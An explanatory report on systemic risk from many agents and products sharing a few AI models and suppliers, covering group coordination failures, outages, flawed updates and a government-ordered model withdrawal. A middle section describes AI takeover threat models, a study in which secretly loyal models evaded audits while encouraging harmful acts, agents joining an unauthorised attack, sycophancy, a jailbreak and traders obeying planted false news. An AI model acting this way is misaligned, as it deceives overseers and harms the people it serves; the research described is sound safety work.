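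How far a repair reaches depends on how each copy came about.

| Model with the flaw | What has to happen for the repair to reach it |
|---|---|
| The supplier's current hosted model | The supplier changes it once, for everyone |
| An older hosted version that a customer still uses | The customer switches, or the supplier repairs that version too |
| A downloaded copy | The user installs the new weights |
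| A fine-tuned version, hosted or downloaded | Someone repeats the fine-tuning on the repaired model |
| A student that learned the flaw from this model | The student's developer retrains or repairs it |
| Another supplier's model that trained on the same documents | That supplier finds and repairs the flaw itself |

The argument that a supplier can fix a flaw once for everyone holds fully only for the first row. Further down the table, the supplier may not know whom to warn. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* used eight models that volunteers had trained on answers "attributed to" Claude Opus 4.5, and a fault notice from Anthropic might not reach anyone who runs them. The scheduling firm can ask which base model its own model comes from and which other models' answers it was trained on, so that it knows whose fault notices to follow.

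## What happens when many agents run on one model?

Agents can do more damage together because one agent's action can change the situation the others face. When two hospitals' models misread the same referral letter, each mistake affects the hospital using that model. But if every hospital's agent sends patients to the same regional scanner because it has the earliest free slot, the queue grows even though each booking makes sense on its own. A supplier can also create large numbers of similar agents cheaply by running millions of copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that developers still test AI systems in isolation.

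### When every agent makes the same sensible choice

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so the group could have finished in two rounds. In one test, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had accepted and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that remained went back to A, which left two jobs unfinished after three rounds. When the researchers hid the request counts, the jobs finished sooner.

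In another test, server A had broken down and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had jobs left, and the researchers showed them all a record of a successful request to A. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine then chose A in all 24 groups. A could process only six of their jobs, while server B stood idle. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success at A, but would have been certain to succeed at B if it alone had switched. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused, although the information they received was correct.

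In two of the models, giving each agent a different number, with no instructions on how to use it, led the agents in a group to spread out and complete more jobs. Each server's overall share of requests barely changed. The improvement suggests that the crowding came partly from identical inputs. A firm that runs many copies of one model can therefore reduce crowding easily, provided it knows that the copies compete for something.

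### Separate agents for separate users

Agents may also fail to work together because each one serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. One setting was a fully booked outpatient clinic, where urgent patients called during the morning. To fit one in, an agent had to give them a routine patient's slot, then rebook and notify the displaced patient. This counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment before their deadline and the displaced patient got a new one.

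The table shows success rates when information about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. Agents in a team could message one another and read shared patient notes.

| Model | One agent for all patients | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

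The gap was much smaller for three of the five models when each patient gave all the facts in one call. It was wider in some other settings. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams running on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. Larger teams were also more passive, with the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all falling from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four members to sixteen.

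These results show that a model can do a job well alone but badly in a group of its own copies, so a supplier's test of one agent would not reveal the problem. The copies also behaved alike. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care. But the single agent ran on the same model and did better, so the model alone does not explain the group's worse results. Because each team used only one model, the study cannot show whether a mixed team would have done better or worse.

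Having a single agent manage each shared calendar would create a single point of failure, although the results could be read as a case for more centralisation of this kind. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar also warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that agents controlled by large platforms would probably deepen surveillance and make it harder for people to leave those platforms. They want users to control their own agents.

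Paliskara and colleagues found that users did not have to give up their own agents to get good results. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5's teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Different settings needed different remedies. People who share a calendar or a budget may also have nobody with the authority to instruct all their agents.

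### Traders that react alike

In a financial market, agents affect one another through prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) first tests whether different models trade alike. The researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. A trader should respond to the gap, for example by buying an asset that is worth $120 and sells for $100. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and measured how closely the remaining behaviour of each pair of models moved together.

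More capable models behaved more alike. Two models' average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether they shared a supplier, explained 58% of the variation in how alike pairs behaved. Sharing a supplier had no statistically significant effect. Averaging many such models would still leave about half of one model's variance, because averaging does not remove the errors they share. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more suppliers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

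The evidence on suppliers is thin, though. Seven models make 21 pairs, and only three of those could have shared a supplier, according to the paper's list of models, so the study could easily miss a real effect. The 21 pairs are not independent evidence about capability either, because each model appears in six of them. The behaviour that remains after the subtraction is also not necessarily error, since two good traders may rightly react the same way to a price trend. Kim and colleagues' much larger study of wrong answers gave mixed results on whether accuracy matters more than the supplier.

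Ross and colleagues then simulated a market over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. As the share of model traders rose, the average gap between price and true value fell for all three model families tested. When the models had good information, their similarity helped because they all pushed the price towards the true value.

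The researchers next gave every model trader the same false commentary in every round. Eight messages said that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high, and told traders to use a lower figure. A trader that follows this advice will cut an estimate of $120 to about $96 or less, and sell at $100 when it should buy. The pricing error now rose with the share of model traders. When they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

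| Model | Pricing error with sound information, all traders using the model | Orders in the right direction under false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash models | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 42% |

With neutral commentary, every order the three models placed was in the right direction. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst on both measures, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

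Each simulated market contained only one model family. Such an experiment can show what copies of one model do to a market, but not whether a mixture of models would do better. Ross and colleagues offer a formula that helps to separate the possibilities. Let a be the variance in behaviour that agents share because they belong to the same model family, b the variance that all agents share because of their common circumstances, and c the variance peculiar to each agent. The correlation between two agents is then

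same family: (a + b) / (a + b + c)

different families: b / (a + b + c)

If a, b and c are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 within a family and 0.2 between families. Mixing families removes a from the correlation between traders of different families but leaves b. The false commentary went to every trader, so it added to b. It misled all three models when they were tested separately, so a market that mixed them would probably have failed too.

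The experiment is therefore better evidence about shared information than about shared weights. It also depended on models following an instruction planted in their news, and it had no comparison with human traders who read the same messages. The same problem could arise in healthcare. If hospitals' agents all read a false notice that a regional scanner was closed, they could all send patients elsewhere, even if their models came from different suppliers.

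### Why a fleet on one model earns no credit for diversification

A bank with many unrelated loans can hold a smaller reserve than it would need to cover each loan separately, because the loans will rarely all fail at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask whether a fleet of agents should get a similar reduction for diversification. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They measure bad outcomes by expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which make up a chosen share of all days.

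In the earlier example of a thousand hospitals, each hospital's agent fails on 1% of days. Each hospital therefore averages one failure per day over its own worst 1% of days, and these averages add up to 1,000. The table compares this total with the average number of failures per day over the whole group's worst 1% of days.

| Cause of the failures | Failures on the worst 1% of days | Credit for diversification |
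|---|---|---|
| Unrelated faults | About 19 | 98% |
| One shared fault causes a tenth of each hospital's failures | About 116 | 88% |
| One shared fault causes every failure | 1,000 | None |

If the faults are unrelated, adding more hospitals lowers the share of them that fail on the worst days. With the partly shared fault, that share never falls below a tenth, however many hospitals join. Nagaraj and Lee prove this kind of limit for fleets of agents that share a foundation model. If all the agents in a fleet fail together, adding more does not lower the share that fail on the worst days.

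One paper calculates an agent's expected harm from the chance of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by how much the agent can reach. Because an attack can raise all three at once, multiplying their separate averages can understate the expected harm. In one of the paper's invented examples, attacks occur in only 3% of an agent's sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions, and multiplying the averages gives less than half of the true expected harm.

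A reserve of money also can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leak of medical records. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue for prevention, either by removing an agent's ability to take actions that could cause such harm or by limiting how many agents depend on one model. Their conclusion depends partly on the assumption that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption would not hold in a hospital where a clerk must approve every cancellation before it takes effect.

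They state that their numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real deployment or market. Nobody has yet measured how often real agents' harmful actions share a cause, so we cannot use the theory to tell whether a particular fleet resembles the second or third row of the table. Using several models would not remove every common cause. If agents defer to one another more under stress, their actions can be correlated even if they don't share a model.

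A later simulation found a similar limit to the benefit of adding suppliers. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled automated financial advisers that serve many clients through a few foundation models. At the current concentration of chatbot use, their opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, and spreading clients evenly over many suppliers raised this to only 3.5. But shared opinions mostly moved money from one company's shares to another's. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as halving a client's investments after a 15% loss, which could make many accounts sell at about the same time.

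Three changes together cut the worst market-wide selling by 63%: varying these rules, spreading trades over several days, and limiting the agents' share of trading. Diversifying suppliers had almost no effect on it. However, concentration made a compromised supplier much more dangerous, giving it nearly six times the reach it had in a diversified market. The simulated advisers were equations, not language models, and their opinions only modestly changed a fixed investment plan. This limited influence partly explains why their opinions did not cause market-wide selling.

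### From a shared fault to a catastrophe

Some researchers fear that many AI systems could fail together so badly that people could not recover. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will perform well in training because that helps it gain influence. At first such systems are useful and look harmless, so people hand them more and more work. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once, and the systems then gain less by behaving well.

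A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then make a few systems fail. Their failure would put other systems in situations unlike those they were trained on, and those systems would fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. The systems would not have to share a model, since similar incentives and a common shock could be enough.

Agents that share a model can more easily fail together. If training gives a widely used model an aim that its developers did not intend, every copy has that aim. An insider at a supplier, or an outsider who tampered with its training data, might also plant an aim deliberately. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues warned of secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group, and argued that these could help leaders stage a coup. The table lists what has to happen in each scenario.

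| Step | Correlated automation failure | Misaligned aim in every copy | Hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem arises | Training produces systems that seek influence | Training gives one model an unintended aim | Someone trains a model to serve them secretly |
| Nobody notices | The systems behave well while people can still correct them | The model behaves well in tests | The model behaves normally until it meets a certain condition |
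| The systems gain power | Society comes to depend on many of them | Customers give its copies important work | Governments, armed forces or AI developers adopt it |
| They act together | A shock starts a chain of failures | Copies see the same opportunity or coordinate | Copies meet the same condition |
| People cannot recover | Too much depends on the failed systems | The copies resist correction or have done lasting harm | The person they serve has already taken control |

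Evidence of where the problem originates is strongest for hidden loyalties, because researchers have deliberately trained them into models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that could help this politician, the models encouraged harmful acts in about 70% of test conversations. They did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without such views and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

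It is much less clear how often training produces influence-seeking systems by accident, and Christiano says he does not know. It could be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence and few match what developers intend. But developers change models gradually, so a model may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence.

Concealment is also easier to demonstrate for planted loyalties. Lamerton and Roger questioned their models in five ways, including asking directly and starting a confession for the model to finish. None of these methods exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model was loyal to, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts.

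Another model did pick out suspicious examples in the training data, but less precisely when they made up a smaller share of it. The loyalty was narrow, and the models only gave advice, without planning or carrying out anything. The experiment therefore supports the claim that outside tests can miss a loyalty, but not the claim that a model could secretly run a coup.

The step in which systems gain power is partly under way, since a few model families already underlie most of the widely used agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. But society is still far from needing these agents to function. If a hospital's scheduling agent stops working, for example, the hospital can go back to booking appointments by telephone, at least while it still employs clerks who know how.

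There is better evidence that agents can act together. The server experiment shows that copies of a model can make the same choice at the same moment without exchanging messages. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack, and that most of the activity came from one internal model (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

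Only argument supports the last step. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives as one reason for concern that AI systems could become so numerous and fast that people no longer understand what is happening. Christiano also says that people who quickly fix every small failure may never get a warning serious enough to make them act. But the 2019 essay acknowledges that any precise account of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

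Small disagreements about each step lead to large disagreements about the whole scenario. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the catastrophe has about a 3% chance of happening. If each step has an 80% chance, its chance rises to about 33%. Nobody has measurements that could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Studying one model and correcting every copy

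People who prefer a few well-guarded models can reply that identical copies are easier to understand than a mixed population. A researcher who finds a dangerous aim in one copy has found it in all of them. Researchers can also run the same copy through thousands of test situations, wiping its memory after each one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones, asking what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. One such investigation could help everyone who uses the model.

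A single correction can also change many agents. In the clinic experiment, one set of instructions changed the habits of every agent in a team. Retraining a hosted model could fix a flaw for all its users, but not in downloaded copies or other models that had inherited it.

This reply holds only if the study finds the problem. Lamerton and Roger's audits of the finished models mostly failed, and the check that worked needed the training data, which suppliers of closed models rarely share. Correction can also go wrong. Christiano warns that if developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. Researchers would also have to test copies in groups, because an agent that chooses the better server looks faultless when tested alone.

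Whether fewer models are safer also depends on how many have to fail before a catastrophe occurs. Suppose each model has an independent 5% chance of having a dangerous aim that nobody detects. With one shared model, there is a 5% chance that every agent has such an aim. With twenty separate models, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does, but the chance that most of them do is about one in two billion.

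If a single bad model could cause the catastrophe alone, for instance by helping someone seize an army, having fewer models to guard is safer. But a catastrophe that requires most systems to fail at once is less likely with many models, provided they are different enough. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well acquire the same aim, which would bring the chance that most of them fail much closer to 5%.

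## What happens when a supplier interrupts, changes or withdraws a model?

Suppliers already interrupt, change and withdraw the models that downstream systems depend on, whereas hidden aims and chains of failure are still mostly hypothetical. When a supplier does this, the firm behind the scheduling agent may have to find a replacement model overnight.

### Three services down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. The monitoring service Pulsetic copied Anthropic's status entries in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and OpenAI's in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The technology magazine WIRED reported the times for Grok. Times in the table are in UTC.

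| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Mythos and Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5) | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 | 16:55 | A "routing error" |
| Gemini | None recorded | – | – |

On these figures, all three services were disrupted at the same time for 78 minutes. OpenAI told WIRED that its fault lasted only from 14:43 to 15:17, which would shorten the overlap to 34 minutes.

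Some models kept working. Google recorded no Gemini incident, although Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (2026) counted about 500 Gemini complaints on Downdetector, a website where people report outages. Anthropic did not list Claude Sonnet 5 among the affected models, though it had a separate 19-minute problem earlier that day. OpenAI's notice covered ChatGPT and Codex but not its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model, so a scheduling agent that used the API may have kept running. But Duke University's status notice *AI* (2026) warned users that other applications relying on OpenAI's models could be disrupted.

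Nobody has named a cause common to all three outages. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, so Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. However, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure was at fault. The cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft reported no major incidents, and neither did Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. According to ITPro, some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but they had no evidence.

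The timing could also be a coincidence. OpenAI alone logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, according to Notebookcheck. If each of the three companies had an incident under way 5% of the time, all three would overlap by chance for about an hour a year. If incidents as serious as these took up only 0.5% of the time, they would overlap for an average of four seconds a year. One cannot judge how suspicious the timing was without knowing how rare such incidents are at each company.

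### What the outage figures measure

The most widely reported sign that outages are becoming more common comes from Ookla, which measures internet services. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla analysed 3.72 million US problem reports sent to Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It classed a day as a "high-signal disruption day" for a service if that service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period.

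ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

The definition probably exaggerates the rise for Claude. Ookla found almost no complaints about Claude in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July, as more people began to use it. The quiet months make up about 195 of the study's 471 days. The median day has the 236th-lowest number of complaints, so if the quiet months had the lowest numbers, the median day is among the quietest 15% of days after mid-July. If the normal number of complaints then grew fivefold because Claude had more users, a day with twice the new normal number would count as a disruption.

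ChatGPT has the opposite problem. It always receives many reports, so fewer of its bad days pass the threshold, even though it had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including one with about 68,000.

Complaint counts also depend on how many people notice a fault and report it. On 3 September, Downdetector received more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT in the United States and about 1,400 about Claude. But Pulsetic's own count of user reports peaked at 11 an hour for OpenAI and 185 an hour for Claude, and Pulsetic classed Claude's outage as major and OpenAI's as minor. Neither count would include an agent that failed while nobody was watching, and a silent failure may produce no complaints at all.

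Suppliers' own figures suggest that Claude was unreliable in early 2026. Anthropic reported that its API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). This amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. By early September the 90-day figure had risen to 99.5%, compared with 99.94% for OpenAI's API. These percentages average over many models and customers, so they can hide individual failures. Notebookcheck found that OpenAI's status page showed 100% availability for Codex the day after the September outage.

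Both September figures are better than the 1% failure rate of the separate agents in the earlier example of 100 hospitals, but neither meets the 0.02% target for a shared model when harm grows with the square of the number of failures. The failure rate of Claude's API would be 25 times that target and OpenAI's three times, before counting wrong answers.

### Two suppliers with a shared cause

Suppose the firm can use either of two suppliers, and each is down 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together for

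0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 minutes = 13 minutes a year

If a tenth of each supplier's outages come from a shared cause, such as a data centre that both use, that cause takes both down for 0.05% of the year, or 263 minutes. The remaining outages are independent and overlap by chance for about 11 minutes, so both suppliers are down at once for about four and a half hours a year.

| Suppliers | Hours without any model, independent outages | Hours without any model, a tenth of outages shared |
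|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8 hours | 43.8 hours |
| Two | 13 minutes | 4 hours 33 minutes |
| Three | 4 seconds | 4 hours 23 minutes |

A second supplier still removes about 90% of the downtime. A third removes only ten more minutes if the shared cause also affects it, so the firm would gain more from a second supplier that does not share the first one's infrastructure. Such a supplier is hard to identify because, as Notebookcheck points out, outsiders can rarely tell which data centres a service uses. Suppliers may also change data centres without telling customers.

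### Changes that keep the model's name

A change to a model can be harder to notice than an outage. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, is the best-known case of a flawed change passing a supplier's own tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

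The automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, then took about a day to return everyone to the earlier version. This quick reversal supports the argument that a central supplier can repair a fault for everyone at once. But OpenAI's account concerns an update to ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about products other companies had built on GPT-4o.

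A model can also get worse without any retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong type of server, their later requests were likely to go there too. The other two faults disrupted the step in which the model chooses its next token. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

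The effect on customers depended on which cloud service they used. The first fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud, and less than 0.0004% through Google's. Two hospitals can therefore use the same weights and get outputs of different quality, and a hospital can reduce some risks by using another company's servers without changing its model.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic only opened the investigation that found the faults in late August. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults showed up differently on different platforms.

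In spring 2026, changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, again led to weeks of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three decisions. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. A change meant to clear old reasoning once from an idle session instead cleared it at every turn, so the agent lost the record of why it was doing things. Anthropic also instructed the agent to write shorter messages, which lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%.

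| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering version of GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 4 days |
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
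| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Limit on message length in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

These changes lasted days or weeks, whereas the outages of 3 September lasted hours. A fault in 0.8% of requests over 24 days affects as many requests as a complete outage of about four and a half hours. Many of the affected requests will still get a usable answer, but nobody knows which answers to check.

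The lost-reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, but it illustrates the danger of relying on one model as a reviewer.

### What pinning a version can and cannot do

A firm can prevent some unwanted changes by pinning its model, which means naming one exact version in every request. For example, claude-fable-5-20260609 refers to the version of Claude Fable 5 dated 9 June 2026. A more general name might refer to a different version next month. Pinning lets the firm test a new version before its hospitals use it.

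Pinning would not have prevented the server faults of 2025, because customers had asked for the right model and the supplier ran it badly. It also does not freeze the supplier's other software. The three changes in 2026 also affected Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents, but did not affect the API. A firm that called the API from its own agent software would have avoided all three, while a firm that used the toolkit could have had trouble even though the model was unchanged. Pinning also keeps a model's flaws in place until the firm moves to a version that fixes them.

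The firm can watch for such problems by sending the model the same test bookings every day. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, 100 tests have a 55% chance of including at least one affected request. If only one in ten affected requests produces a wrong booking, the chance of seeing an error falls to 8%. The tests could also all reach healthy servers while a hospital's requests keep going to a faulty one. Daily tests are therefore good at catching a sharp fall in quality, but the firm also needs to check a sample of real bookings to catch smaller ones.

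### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer to comply.

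All users, including Americans, therefore lost access to the models because of an order about only some of them. Suppliers don't usually need to know their customers' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check it. Checking nationality would be even harder for the firm behind the scheduling agent, because the people whose messages reach the model are a hospital's patients.

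The government cited national security, but its letter gave no specific details, according to Anthropic. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported the jailbreak. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they obtained information about how to carry out a cyberattack.

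Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities found in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and Anthropic had checked that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no supplier can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all releases of leading models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear legal process.

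Anthropic had an obvious stake in this argument, and the government published too little of its evidence for outsiders to judge which side was right. The dispute hardly mattered to a downstream firm, because the model stopped working either way.

On 26 June the government allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's direct customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

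Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user when it does so. Some users soon complained that it also blocked basic biology questions and ordinary programming work. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in June could not assume that its results still held in July, because another model might now answer some of its requests.

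### How much harm the withdrawal did

Anthropic's other models all stayed available, and Opus 4.8 became the usual substitute. Cosmic, which sells website management software, moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). A developer writing in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also switched to Opus 4.8 and reported that no project stalled. Others had too little warning. Business Tech Navigator (2026) reports that requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began to return "model not found" errors.

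There is little evidence of serious harm to downstream systems, but these accounts are weak evidence that there was none. Cosmic wants customers to think its product is reliable, and people whose systems failed may not have written about it. More importantly, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms could have built a product around it, and most still had working software for an older model. A sudden order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would be a much harder test of downstream systems.

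The US government had also cut customers off from a supplier before this order. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that this label prevented the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. A hospital outside the United States that keeps two American suppliers for safety could lose both, even if they share no data centre, because the US government could order both to stop serving foreigners.

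### Scheduled retirements

Most withdrawals are routine, and suppliers normally announce them months ahead. They retire old models because keeping them in service ties up hardware and staff. New versions arrive quickly. Between February and September 2026, customers of Anthropic's Opus line could have used versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Opus 4.6 was still in service in September, so a firm did not have to switch to every new release, but it could not plan on keeping one version for the life of a hospital contract.

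Notice gives the firm time to repeat its tests on the new version and adjust its prompt. It also creates a small common-mode risk, since every customer still on the old version must switch by the same date. If the replacement misreads "review in six weeks", many hospitals may start making that mistake in the same month. The firm can reduce this risk by moving a few hospitals early and checking how their bookings turn out before moving the rest.

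### Why an agent is hard to move

The scheduling firm may be able to switch models by changing one string in its software, but the new model will behave differently. The firm wrote its prompt by trial and error, adding instructions to correct the old model's tendencies. The new model might ask a patient for confirmation where the old one went ahead, or write a date in a format that the calendar software rejects.

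Even suppliers find this difficult with their own products. Anthropic adapts Claude Code to each new model before release. Opus 4.7 wrote at greater length than its predecessor, so this work included the instruction about shorter messages. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a problem, but a wider set of tests later showed that it had made both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 worse. A firm of twenty people will find such effects harder to anticipate.

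Claude Marketplaces (2026), an unofficial digest of news about Claude, lists technical changes that developers had to make for Fable 5. Software that called the API directly had to recognise a new signal indicating that the model had refused a request. Fable 5 also split text into about 30% more tokens than older models did. At the same price per token, the same text would cost about 30% more, and a prompt that had filled 80% of a fixed token limit would no longer fit.

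The terms of use can differ too. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. A hospital that had promised its patients that no outside company would store their messages could not switch to Fable 5, even if the model handled appointments well.

The firm may also need to revise its tests. A test that looks for a particular phrase in the agent's reply can fail because the new model words things differently, and one that covers only the old model's known mistakes can miss new ones. The firm should check the finished booking in the calendar, because whether it is correct doesn't depend on which model made it.

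### What a tested fallback requires

Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, gives three conditions for a working fallback. It must run on different infrastructure, someone must have tried it beforehand, and switching to it must not require changing the code. The last condition is easy to meet, because the firm only has to keep the model's address in a settings file. Cornelißen estimates that switching then takes minutes, compared with half a day if the firm has to release new software.

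Testing the fallback beforehand is worth more than adding another supplier. In the earlier example, a second supplier cut the time without a model from 44 hours a year to four and a half. If one switch in five fails because a password has expired or the second model's prompt is out of date, the hospital goes without a model for almost eight more hours a year, while a third supplier would save only ten minutes.

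A firm can keep a fallback model ready by regularly sending it a small share of the work. If the firm sent ten of a hospital's 200 daily bookings to the fallback, it would soon discover an expired password, and it would collect 3,000 results in 300 days. The fallback needs its own prompt and its own evidence of reliability. If that evidence is weaker than the main model's, the firm can give the fallback fewer permissions, for example by letting it make appointments but not cancel them.

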